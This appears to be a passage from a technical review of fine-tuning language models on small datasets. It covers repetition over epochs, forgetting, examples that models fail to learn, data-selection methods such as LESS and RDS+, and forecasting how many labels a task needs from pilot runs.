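Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B scored more than twice as high after 16 passes over 3,200 examples as after one pass over 16 times as many. With more passes, Olmo3-7B's score stayed level and Qwen3-8B's fell. Qwen3-4B peaked earlier, at 29.1% after eight passes, and scored only 12.4% after 128. The researchers chose each model's learning rate using single-pass runs, so the settings probably did not favour repetition. But they used only one random seed.

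O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples of each of their four business tasks, for one, two, four or eight epochs. Held-out loss reached its minimum by about two epochs in every run and then rose, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. In a follow-up on three of the four tasks, they used up to 15,000 examples and up to four epochs. In all 12 comparisons, training on 10,000 fresh examples gave a lower loss than an equal amount of training on 5,000 repeated ones, by 16% on average. A larger training set did not make longer training worthwhile, and in five of the six combinations of model and task the lowest loss came from 15,000 examples and two epochs. They recommend adding fresh examples and stopping at around two epochs.

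### Where the results conflict

Most of the conflict comes from which measure is used. Held-out loss rose with repetition in both studies, while task scores held steady or improved up to about eight passes. O'Neill and colleagues' judge rated the eight-epoch models as good as the two-epoch ones or better. The researchers argue for stopping at two epochs because of the loss and the damage to other abilities.

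The studies also held different things fixed. Kopiczko and colleagues used fewer distinct examples when they made more passes, so their comparison does not show that fresh examples are worthless. With the number of passes held at 16, more examples also helped in their study. Going from 400 to 1,600 mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B raised Olmo3-7B's average from 26.1% to 35.5%. The same increase added only 0.2 points when a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the solutions.

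Loss began to rise after about two epochs on all four business tasks, even though their average response length differed 18-fold, so response length does not explain the rise. But length probably explains why repetition raised the reasoning scores so much. After one pass, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its attempts within the 30,000-token limit, and an unfinished attempt has no answer to score. After 32 passes, it finished 89%.

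After one pass over 51,200 examples, Olmo3-7B finished 244 of its 792 attempts at GPQA questions and got 43.0% of those right. After 16 passes over 3,200 examples, it finished 781 and got 40.6% of those right, so its accuracy on finished attempts had not improved. This comparison may slightly understate the benefit of repetition, because the attempts that the single-pass model finished were perhaps on the easier questions. Even so, on GPQA the model seems mainly to have learned to stop and answer. A classifier that writes one word has much less to gain from learning this.

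Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, found no benefit from repeating examples when the model could already do the task. He tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, using either 579 solutions about eight times each or 4,480 solutions once each, with the same number of updates. Both tuned models solved about 95% of 221 held-out competition problems. The original model also solved about 95% when the software started its reasoning for it.

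The kind of task may also matter, independently of length. Neither study varied one while holding the other fixed, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

### How loss can rise while answers improve

Held-out loss depends on the probability the model gives to the exact wording of one particular response. Most problems have many good solutions, and a model that strongly favours one way of writing them will give low probability to the others.

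Repeated passes over the training data can raise held-out loss while making the model less likely to make a mistake. Suppose that at some point in a solution, two next words are equally good and a third would ruin the argument. In this invented example, the model gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 before the repeated passes, and 0.978, 0.02 and 0.002 afterwards. If held-out solutions use each good word half the time, the average loss at this point rises from 0.71 to 1.97. But the chance of the bad word falls from 2% to 0.2%, so over a solution with 100 such points, the chance of avoiding every bad word rises from 13% to 82%.

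Kopiczko and colleagues found that as the number of passes grew, the model concentrated its probability on fewer words, even on held-out text where its loss was rising. They suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model already had, but regard the cause as an open problem.

A team tuning on a small set should choose the number of passes by scoring answers to held-out cases rather than by loss alone. If scoring is expensive, the share of training tokens that the model predicts correctly is a useful signal of when to stop. In the reasoning experiments, once that share was close to 100%, further passes improved scores little or not at all, and sometimes lowered them.

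### Repetition and later training

Two models with equal scores can react differently to further training. After tuning his models on mathematics, Sheikh trained them again on ordinary, unrelated instructions. He also tested a third version, which was trained on the same 579 problems as many times as the first, but with a different correct solution nearly every time. The table gives the share of competition problems solved.

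| Mathematics training | Before further training | After one epoch on 8,544 instructions | After 20 updates at three times the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight passes | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| 4,480 solutions, one pass | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| 579 problems, new solutions on each pass | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The damage came from repeating the same texts, not from having few problems. It was worse when a stronger model had written the solutions, as in s1 and LIMO. In that case, the version trained on repeated solutions fell to 33.7% after the 20 harsh updates. A checkpoint saved after about three passes over the original solutions still scored 94.0% after the same updates, but in one of the tests a larger model and a model from another family were already fragile by that point.

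Five updates on new mathematics solutions, 160 examples in all, closed 98% of the gap with the model trained on 4,480 solutions, which shows that the ability was still there. Mixing a few of the original solutions into a gentler version of the later training, as 6.25% of each batch, prevented most of the damage. A firm that tunes a model only once can ignore this problem, but one that retrains the same model every few months should keep the old examples and include some each time. All these experiments used LoRA, and Sheikh notes that they concern skills the original model already had.

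### Variation between runs

The random seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters, and it can noticeably change the result when there are few examples. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports results over five seeds on standard language tasks. The standard deviation in accuracy was 3.6 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect with only 400 training questions, and 3.5 points on MultiRC, a reading test. No seed was reliably better than the others, including 42, which some practitioners consider lucky.

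With a standard deviation of 3.6 points, two runs that differ only in their seed will be about four points apart on average. A three-point difference between two settings, each run once, is therefore almost no evidence that one is better. Averaging five runs of each setting reduces the standard deviation of each average to 1.6 points.

Direct measurements for models above seven billion parameters with only a few hundred labels are scarce. Sheikh's results suggest that some outcomes can vary greatly between runs. He repeated his design with new sets of problems, orders and starting values. Under the same 20 harsh updates, the models trained on repeated solutions always lost more than those trained on solutions seen once, but the difference ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points, so nobody could have predicted its size from one run.

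Some of the variation in measured forgetting comes from the test. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) ran the untuned Qwen3-8B three times on a 198-question version of GPQA and got 48.0%, 56.6% and 53.5%. A five-point drop on that test after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of forgetting.

### What the model forgets

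Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 256, making one pass over either general instructions or recent news articles. To measure forgetting, he ran the tuned model on Wikipedia text and took its average negative log-probability for the words that the original model would have predicted. Forgetting rose in a straight line as the fine-tuning loss fell:

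$$F = s - c\,L$$

Here F is forgetting, L is the fine-tuning loss, and s and c are fitted constants. The slope c was 1.73 for instructions and 1.06 for news, so lowering the loss by 0.1 raised forgetting by about 0.17 and 0.11 respectively. The line explained about 95% of the variation for instructions and 97% for news, whatever the rank. Kalajdzievski concludes that neither stopping early nor training fewer parameters avoids forgetting, because each reduces it only by also reducing what the model learns.

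This measure counts every change in the model's predictions as a loss, including harmless ones. After 6,400 instruction examples, the model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions had fallen only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but its answers matched the original model's on just 67.2% of the questions. It had become right on some questions and wrong on others. A team that needs consistent answers between versions might care about these changes, but most users would notice only the two-point drop in accuracy.

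Some losses are much larger. O'Neill and colleagues tested their models on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Qwen3-8B, fully fine-tuned on the support task, scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. This was one of the steepest falls, and scores dropped with further epochs in only about half of the combinations they tried. Models trained with LoRA adapters lost about as much as fully fine-tuned ones. How the learning rate changes during training seems to matter too. In a single test of eight epochs on the support task, the model scored 0.39 when the rate decayed towards the end and 0.15 when it stayed constant.

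Kopiczko and colleagues measured forgetting with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and got a different result. Repeating 200 examples caused less forgetting than the same number of updates in a single pass over a larger set. Both findings can be true, because MMLU as they ran it compares the probabilities of the answer options, so a model can keep its score even if it no longer keeps to word limits. Their base models also hadn't been instruction-tuned, so they had no instruction tuning to forget.

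Ashkboos and colleagues show that forgetting can be close to zero. They tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA to sort financial headlines into 35 types of event. In their five best settings, IFEval scores stayed between 0.843 and 0.848, compared with 0.843 before tuning, while accuracy on the headlines rose from 77% to 80% or a little more. All five settings used a single pass over the training data and a low learning rate. After allowing for LoRA's scale factor, most used steps about a fortieth the size of those in O'Neill and colleagues' work, which may be why there was so little forgetting.

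However, the researchers picked those five from 432 training runs, and one condition was scoring above the untuned model on every general test. Good retention was thus partly a result of the selection. The training set also had 200,000 examples, each with only a short label to learn. With a thousand examples, steps that small might teach the model too little to be useful.

Narrow tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *DataRx* that mixing in a few safety examples helps if they target the model's weak points.

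### Examples that training fails to teach

A model can also finish fine-tuning without having learned some of its training examples. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo2 models until the training loss levelled off, then tested them on the same examples. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the training response as the correct option, and asked it five times. They counted an example as unlearned if the model never chose correctly. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of the examples were unlearned.

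That figure may be too high. A model tuned to write an answer has not been trained to pick it from a list, so some of the failures may come from the format of the test. The result seems at odds with Olmo3-7B, which after 32 passes predicted every training token it was tested on, but the two may be compatible because a model can predict each next word of a response from all the words before it without necessarily learning the point of the response well enough to recognise it.

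Xue and colleagues trace the failures to five causes, and tested a remedy for each.

| Cause | Remedy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks background knowledge that the example relies on | Further pretraining on texts about the subject | 9.4 to 14.1 points |
| The model confidently believes something else | Further pretraining on reliable sources | 1.6 to 2.8 points |
| Similar examples have contradictory labels | Remove wrong labels and keep the remaining conflicts in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 points |
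| Later examples overwrite earlier ones | Shuffle the whole set and repeat examples that the model is losing | 1.2 to 1.5 points |
| Rare or complex examples get too little training | Add epochs until held-out loss starts to rise | 1.8 to 1.9 points |

The gains come from different tests, so they rank the causes only roughly. Missing knowledge still stands out, and more passes over the same examples barely helped with it. Gekhman and colleagues likewise found that a model is slow to learn facts it did not already know. Xue and colleagues filled the gaps with about 20 retrieved documents for each unknown entity, mixed into four times as much general text, which is far more work than most teams with a small dataset plan for.

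Contradictory labels are easier to fix, and they matter more in a small set because there are fewer correct examples to outweigh them. If a hospital pays for a thousand expert labels and 15% have no effect on the model, it has wasted the money spent on about 150 of them. Running the tuned model on its training cases takes a few minutes. An expert can then read the cases it still gets wrong and check whether the label, the model or the instruction caused the error.

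## Choosing examples and estimating how many are needed

Removing wrong labels is the simplest way to choose examples. Many researchers go further and pick a small part of a large labelled pool, hoping that it will teach a model as much as the whole pool would. A team can skip this selection if any sample of the same size would do nearly as well. Results on mathematics are mixed, since selection seemed to help s1, but traces that were not specially selected did as well as LIMO's.

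A fair test of a method for selecting examples compares it with a random sample of the same size from the same pool. Outperforming a model trained on the whole pool is weaker evidence that the method works, because the pool may contain many errors or irrelevant tasks.

### Scoring each example with a judge

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT score how accurately each response in the 52,002-example Alpaca dataset answered its instruction, from 0 to 5, and then explain the score. They tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 rated the resulting models above those tuned on the full set and those tuned on 9,229 random examples. Three people also compared the larger model with its full-set counterpart on 160 prompts, and the filtered version won 63 times, lost 33 and tied 64.

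Tests with right and wrong answers show a smaller effect. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Random 9,229 | Filtered 9,229 | All 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, hard reasoning tasks | 31.9% | 33.8% | 33.0% |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 25.9% | 26.0% | 25.9% |
| HumanEval, programming | 11.6% | 12.2% | 11.7% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 36.9% | 38.8% | 40.9% |

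Filtering beat random choice by at most two points, and the gap on HumanEval was one problem out of 164. The full set did best on MMLU, so the filter probably removed some useful examples. Training on all 9,229 filtered examples worked better than training on a random 6,000 or 3,000 of them, and matching the full Alpaca set took about 6,000.

### Spreading the choice over the pool

A judge that grades examples one at a time can give top marks to a hundred near-copies. Clustering methods aim for variety instead. In *Maybe Only 0.5% Data Is Needed*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) turned each example into a vector by averaging a language model's internal activations over its tokens, then used k-means to group nearby vectors into clusters. They found the cluster with the most examples of their target task and started with the task example nearest that cluster's centre. They then used k-center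 greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything chosen so far, until the chosen examples covered the full range of the task.

The target task was natural language inference, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the model was Galactica, with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Training data | Share of the pool | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.2% |
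| Everything, four kinds of task | 100% | 54.1% |
| All the inference examples, one instruction wording | 5% | 63.0% |
| Inference examples chosen by k-center | 0.5% | 56.6% |
| Inference examples nearest the centre | 0.5% | 31.7% |

Because the pool was so large, 0.5% of it is about 16,000 examples. Training on these scored 2.6 points higher than training on the whole pool, but 6.3 points lower than training on the full set of inference examples. Cutting the inference examples by nine-tenths therefore lowered the score considerably, and most of the advantage over the whole pool seems to come from leaving out the other tasks and instruction wordings. The last row shows that training on a badly chosen sample can be worse than no training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suspect that one or two of the five source datasets dominated that sample. They did not test a random sample, so this experiment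 cannot show whether k-center selection did better than chance.

### Matching gradients to a target task

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, select examples by estimating how much each one would help with a particular task. The user supplies a handful of labelled examples of that task. If the model takes one small training step on a pool example z, its loss on a target example z′ changes by approximately

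$$\text{loss}(z';\theta_{t+1})-\text{loss}(z';\theta_t)\approx-\eta\,\nabla\text{loss}(z;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\text{loss}(z';\theta_t)$$

where η is the learning rate, θ_t is the model's parameters at step t, and ∇ denotes the gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning z also lowers the loss on z′.

LESS first tunes a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and saves the model after each. For every pool example and every saved model, it then computes the update that the Adam optimizer would make and compresses it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. It compresses the gradients of the target examples in the same way. It then scores each pool example by the cosine similarity between its update and the average target gradient, and keeps the top 5%. Cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of the vectors. Short responses tend to have large gradients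 and would otherwise crowd out long ones.

The pool had about 270,000 examples, so 5% is about 13,500. Each cell below gives the scores from training on a random 5%, on the 5% selected by LESS, and on the whole pool.

| Model | MMLU | TyDi QA, reading in nine languages | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 46.5 / 50.2 / 51.6 | 52.7 / 56.2 / 54.0 | 38.9 / 41.5 / 43.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 53.4 / 54.0 / 54.5 | 53.0 / 54.6 / 54.3 | 47.0 / 50.6 / 50.8 |
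| Mistral-7B | 60.0 / 61.8 / 60.4 | 56.9 / 60.3 / 57.7 | 54.5 / 56.0 / 53.0 |

Selecting examples with LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 2.5 points on average, and beat training on the whole pool in five. LESS also found relevant examples that a keyword search would miss. For a Bengali reading question, the keyword search returned Bengali text from unrelated tasks, while LESS returned an English reading question.

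The method scores each example separately, so two copies of a good example both rank high even though the second adds little. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one data-centre GPU, but they can be reused for other target tasks.

### Random choice from large pools

Selection methods looked much weaker when researchers chose from hundreds of thousands of examples with no particular task in mind. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) used each of six methods to choose 10,000 examples from two pools. OpenHermes has about a million examples, mostly written by models, and the English part of WildChat has about 440,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They also drew five random samples of 10,000 from each pool, and tried a simple method of grouping the pool into clusters and favouring long examples in each. The table gives average scores over tests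 of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following.

| Model and pool | Five random samples | Six selection methods | Long examples | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, OpenHermes | 51.6–54.0 | 47.6–53.5 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3 8B, WildChat | 52.8–54.4 | 51.2–54.6 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 57.0–59.3 | 54.0–59.6 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 58.5–59.6 | 53.8–60.5 | 58.6 | 61.7 |

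Xia, Yu and colleagues report that no selection method was significantly better than random selection. Their significance test would miss a modest improvement, because it compares scores across benchmarks that differ by tens of points. The average scores are more convincing evidence. Six methods in four settings give 24 averages, and five of these beat the best of the five random samples, all by less than a point. If the methods were no better than random selection, each average would have about a one-in-six chance of beating all five random samples, so about four of the 24 would be expected to do so.

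Methods that selected examples only for quality did worst. One selected instructions that averaged just 42 tokens. Another selected examples that the model found hard to predict, and its average score was 47.6 for Llama-3 on OpenHermes. Selecting examples from across clusters raised that score to 52.5, still slightly below the 53.0 average for random selection. A random sample automatically keeps the variety of the pool, which probably explains much of its success. Some of the alternatives also needed a lot of compute, including one diversity method that took five to seven days on eight data-centre GPUs.

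LESS was one of the six methods tested, but its target was 1,000 examples drawn at random from the pool. LESS is designed to find examples for one task, so this was a poor test of it.

### Picking the longest responses

The rule that favours long examples raised Llama-3's average score by two to three points over random selection but did not improve Qwen2's. Part of the gain may come from the extra text in the 10,000 selected examples.

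Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, applied an even simpler rule to the Alpaca set and kept the 1,000 examples with the longest responses. GPT-4 preferred a Llama-2 7B model tuned on these examples in 46.3% of comparisons with one tuned on LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples, and preferred the LIMA model in 28.3%. Human judges, told to ignore length, preferred the model tuned on long responses to one tuned on the full Alpaca set in 71% of 425 comparisons. GPT-4 still preferred the model tuned on long responses when the researchers made the rival Alpaca models write answers of similar length, so a bias toward long answers doesn't fully explain the result. With Llama-2 13B, however, LIMA's examples gave a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions, by 5.6% to 4.8%.

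A ChatGPT grader had given most of the thousand longest examples only 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have discarded them. Two rules that pick almost entirely different examples can therefore both do well, and "quality" is not a single property that a training set must have. Rewriting the responses mattered more than choosing them. After GPT-3.5 had criticised and improved the thousand long responses, Llama-2 7B's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 3.2% to 6.0%, whereas the win rates from training on the original long examples and on LIMA's differed by 0.4 points.

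### Tests with a known target

Selection has done better in recent tests where the researchers specified the target task. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compared nine ways of choosing 10,000 examples, including random choice, from pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million. They tuned Llama-2 7B separately for each of seven tests. The best method, RDS+, compares the model's internal activations on each pool example with its activations on tens to hundreds of examples of the target task. It then cycles through the target examples, selecting the closest match for each in turn, so that no single target example dominates the selection.

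| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not tested |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| Highest loss first | 34.2 | 30.4 |

RDS+ gained from the larger pool because the pool contained more relevant examples. On school mathematics it scored 33.9% with the large pool, compared with 17.4% for a random sample. Several other methods did worse with the larger pool, and some did worse than random selection with both pools. Details of a method also matter, since an earlier version of the idea behind RDS+, which used only the activations at the last token, did worse than random selection in the LESS experiments.

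Ivison and colleagues also compared selection with random choice using equal amounts of computation, this time choosing one training set for all seven tests. Selection requires reading the 5.8 million examples, which takes as much computation as training on nearly a million of them for two epochs, if the examples are similar in length. RDS+ did better than random choice only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. Below that, training on a larger random sample would be a better use of the same computation.

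A team with few labels rarely faces that choice. Running a 7-billion-parameter model over 200,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about a third of the computation of the LIMA run, which is manageable.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested selection methods at budgets of 500 to 10,000 examples, mostly with Llama-2 7B. It tested how methods represent examples separately from how they pick them. Representing examples by their LESS gradients and choosing training examples for each target example in turn did best on three of five tasks. Targeted methods mostly beat random choice at small budgets, but the gap shrank as the budget grew. With another pool of candidate examples, simpler representations matched or beat LESS. In some settings, even the best selection failed to improve on the untuned model, which many earlier studies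 had left out of their comparisons.

They also prove a bound on how much loss the ideal selection can save compared with a random sample of B examples:

$$\text{saving}\le C\left(c\,B^{-1/d}+k\,B^{-1/2}+M+R\right)$$

Here M is the distance between the pool and the target examples, R is the distance that remains after the best possible selection, d is the number of dimensions in the representation, and C, c and k are constants. The first two terms shrink as B grows but M does not, so selection may keep its advantage if most of the pool is irrelevant. The bound is only a rough guide, because it assumes a simpler loss function than a language model's. With LESS's 8,192 dimensions, the bound's first term falls by less than 0.05% between 500 and 10,000 examples, far too slowly to explain the measured decline.

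### The labels behind a selected thousand

All these studies chose from pools that already had responses. The thousand longest Alpaca examples came from 52,000 that an OpenAI model had written, and the AlpaGasus filter needed a second model to grade all 52,000. Labelling a large pool and discarding most of it costs little when models write the labels. But a hospital that pays doctors to label 10,000 records has no reason to discard 9,000 of them unless many of the labels are wrong, because training on those records costs much less than labelling them did.

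For a team with little labelled data, choosing which cases to label is more useful than selecting among cases already labelled. K-center selection can work on unlabelled inputs, and it comes from active learning, the study of which examples to label. Judge scores and LESS gradients can't be used before labelling because both depend on the response.

A team with a few dozen labels can also use them to search a public pool for training data. LESS, which does this, needed only nine target examples for TyDi QA and 69 for BBH. Xia, Malladi and colleagues found that training on the target examples gave much worse results than training on the retrieved data. Retrieval can work for common skills such as reading or arithmetic, but a public pool is unlikely to contain examples of a firm's private rules.

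### Predicting a task's needs from 32 labels

If random examples do nearly as well as selected ones, the main decision is how many to label. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, show that the number needed varies widely by task. They tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks, mostly classification and multiple choice, with 50 to 5,000 examples. Median accuracy rose from 67% with 50 examples to 87% with 1,000 and 94% with 5,000. The untuned model's score on a task was a poor guide to how fast accuracy would improve with more examples. The model initially scored 25% on ordering events and 20% on tracking objects that people swap, but the event task needed far fewer examples.

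To measure a task's data efficiency, Je and Raffel rescale accuracy so that 0 is the untuned model's score and 1 is the best attainable, which they take to be the higher of human performance and the best tuned score. They plot the rescaled accuracy against the number of examples, on a logarithmic scale up to 5,000. The area under the curve is the task's data efficiency. It is near 1 if a few examples are enough and near 0 if accuracy improves only after many. The event-ordering task scored 0.77 and the object-tracking task 0.26.

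Their method estimates A without tuning on the task. The model answers up to 2,500 unlabelled cases, and the software picks 32 at random from the tenth about which the model is least confident. Someone labels those 32. The software computes the gradient for each and takes the median cosine similarity, s, over all pairs. When the gradients agree, learning one hard case should help with the others, so fewer examples should be enough. For Llama-3.1 8B, the prediction is

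$$A = 0.310 + 0.545\,s, \qquad n = 5000^{\,y^{A/(1-A)}}$$

where n is the number of examples needed to close a fraction y of the gap between the untuned score and the best attainable.

The average error in A was 0.086, about a third less than the error of about 0.13 from always guessing the average of the other 29 tasks (calculated from the published values). Small errors in A become large errors in n. For example, if s is 0.2, close to the average, the predicted A is 0.419 and closing 70% of the gap should take about 725 examples. It would take about 370 if the true A were 0.086 higher, and about 1,250 if it were 0.086 lower.

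The forecast can still save money. For a target of 70%, labelling the predicted number of examples first, then more if necessary, led to an average of 219 unneeded labels and one extra training run. Labelling all 5,000 examples at once led to 3,860 unneeded labels. For a target of 95%, starting from the forecast led to 1,115 unneeded labels.

The constants hold only for one model. Fitting them took seven training runs on each of 30 tasks, though others can reuse the result. The correlation was weaker for a Mistral and a Qwen model. The formula also assumes that the model gets close to its best score within 5,000 examples. That assumption failed on MMLU and on a set of medical exam questions, where the model stayed below about 75% of human performance even with 10,000 examples.

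### Planning from a pilot

A team that can afford a few hundred labels can measure the start of its own curve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tuned classifier makes errors on 40% of held-out cases after 250 examples, 32% after 500 and 25.6% after 1,000. The team wants to reach 15%. The power law used for loss curves can also be fitted to the error rate:

$$\text{error}(n) = F + a\,n^{-b}$$

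Here n is the number of examples, F is the floor, and a and b are fitted constants.

If the error floor is zero, each doubling of the dataset multiplies the error by 0.8, so the exponent b is 0.32. Reaching 15% error then takes 1,000 × (25.6/15)^(1/0.32), or about 5,300 examples. If the floor is 10%, the errors above it are 30, 22 and 15.6 percentage points, and the best-fitting line through these on logarithmic scales gives a b of 0.47. To reach 15% error, the error above the floor must fall to 5 points, which takes about 11,000 examples.

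| Assumed floor | Error at 1,000 (fitted) | At 2,000 | At 4,000 | At 8,000 | Examples needed for 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.6% | 20.5% | 16.4% | 13.1% | about 5,300 |
| 10% | 25.7% | 21.3% | 18.2% | 15.9% | about 11,000 |
| 15% | 25.8% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 18.0% | no number is enough |

All three curves pass within half a point of every pilot result, so the pilot results don't show which one is right. With 500 held-out cases, the standard error of the last measurement is about two points. Even with the floor fixed at zero, moving that measurement up or down by two points changes the forecast to about 9,300 or 3,400 examples. A pilot can therefore rule out hopeless plans, but it isn't precise enough to justify ordering exactly 5,300 labels.

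Better measurement improves the estimate more than a more elaborate formula does. The team can draw several random subsets of 250 and 500 from its 1,000 examples, train on each and average the results for each size. The held-out cases should be a random sample of the real work, even if the training examples are not, and the team should not use them to choose the learning rate or the number of epochs. Labelling the held-out cases also costs money, but the team can use the same 500 for every later decision.

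The team can also estimate part of the error floor directly by having two experts label the same cases independently. If the experts are equally reliable and disagree on a fifth of yes-or-no cases, each is wrong on roughly a tenth. A perfect model judged against either expert's labels would then appear to be wrong about 10% of the time, and clearer labelling rules would help more than extra labels.

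The curves differ less on the next batch than on the final total. On every curve, another 1,000 labels would lower the error by 3.8 to 5.1 points, so the team can buy that batch without knowing the floor. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 labels would lower it by 1.6 to 3.3 points. At a hypothetical $5 per label, that step costs $20,000. If 3.3 points wouldn't be worth that much, the team should stop at 4,000. If even 1.6 points would be worth it, the team should go on to 8,000. If 3.3 points would be worth it but 1.6 would not, the team can buy a smaller batch and fit the curves again.
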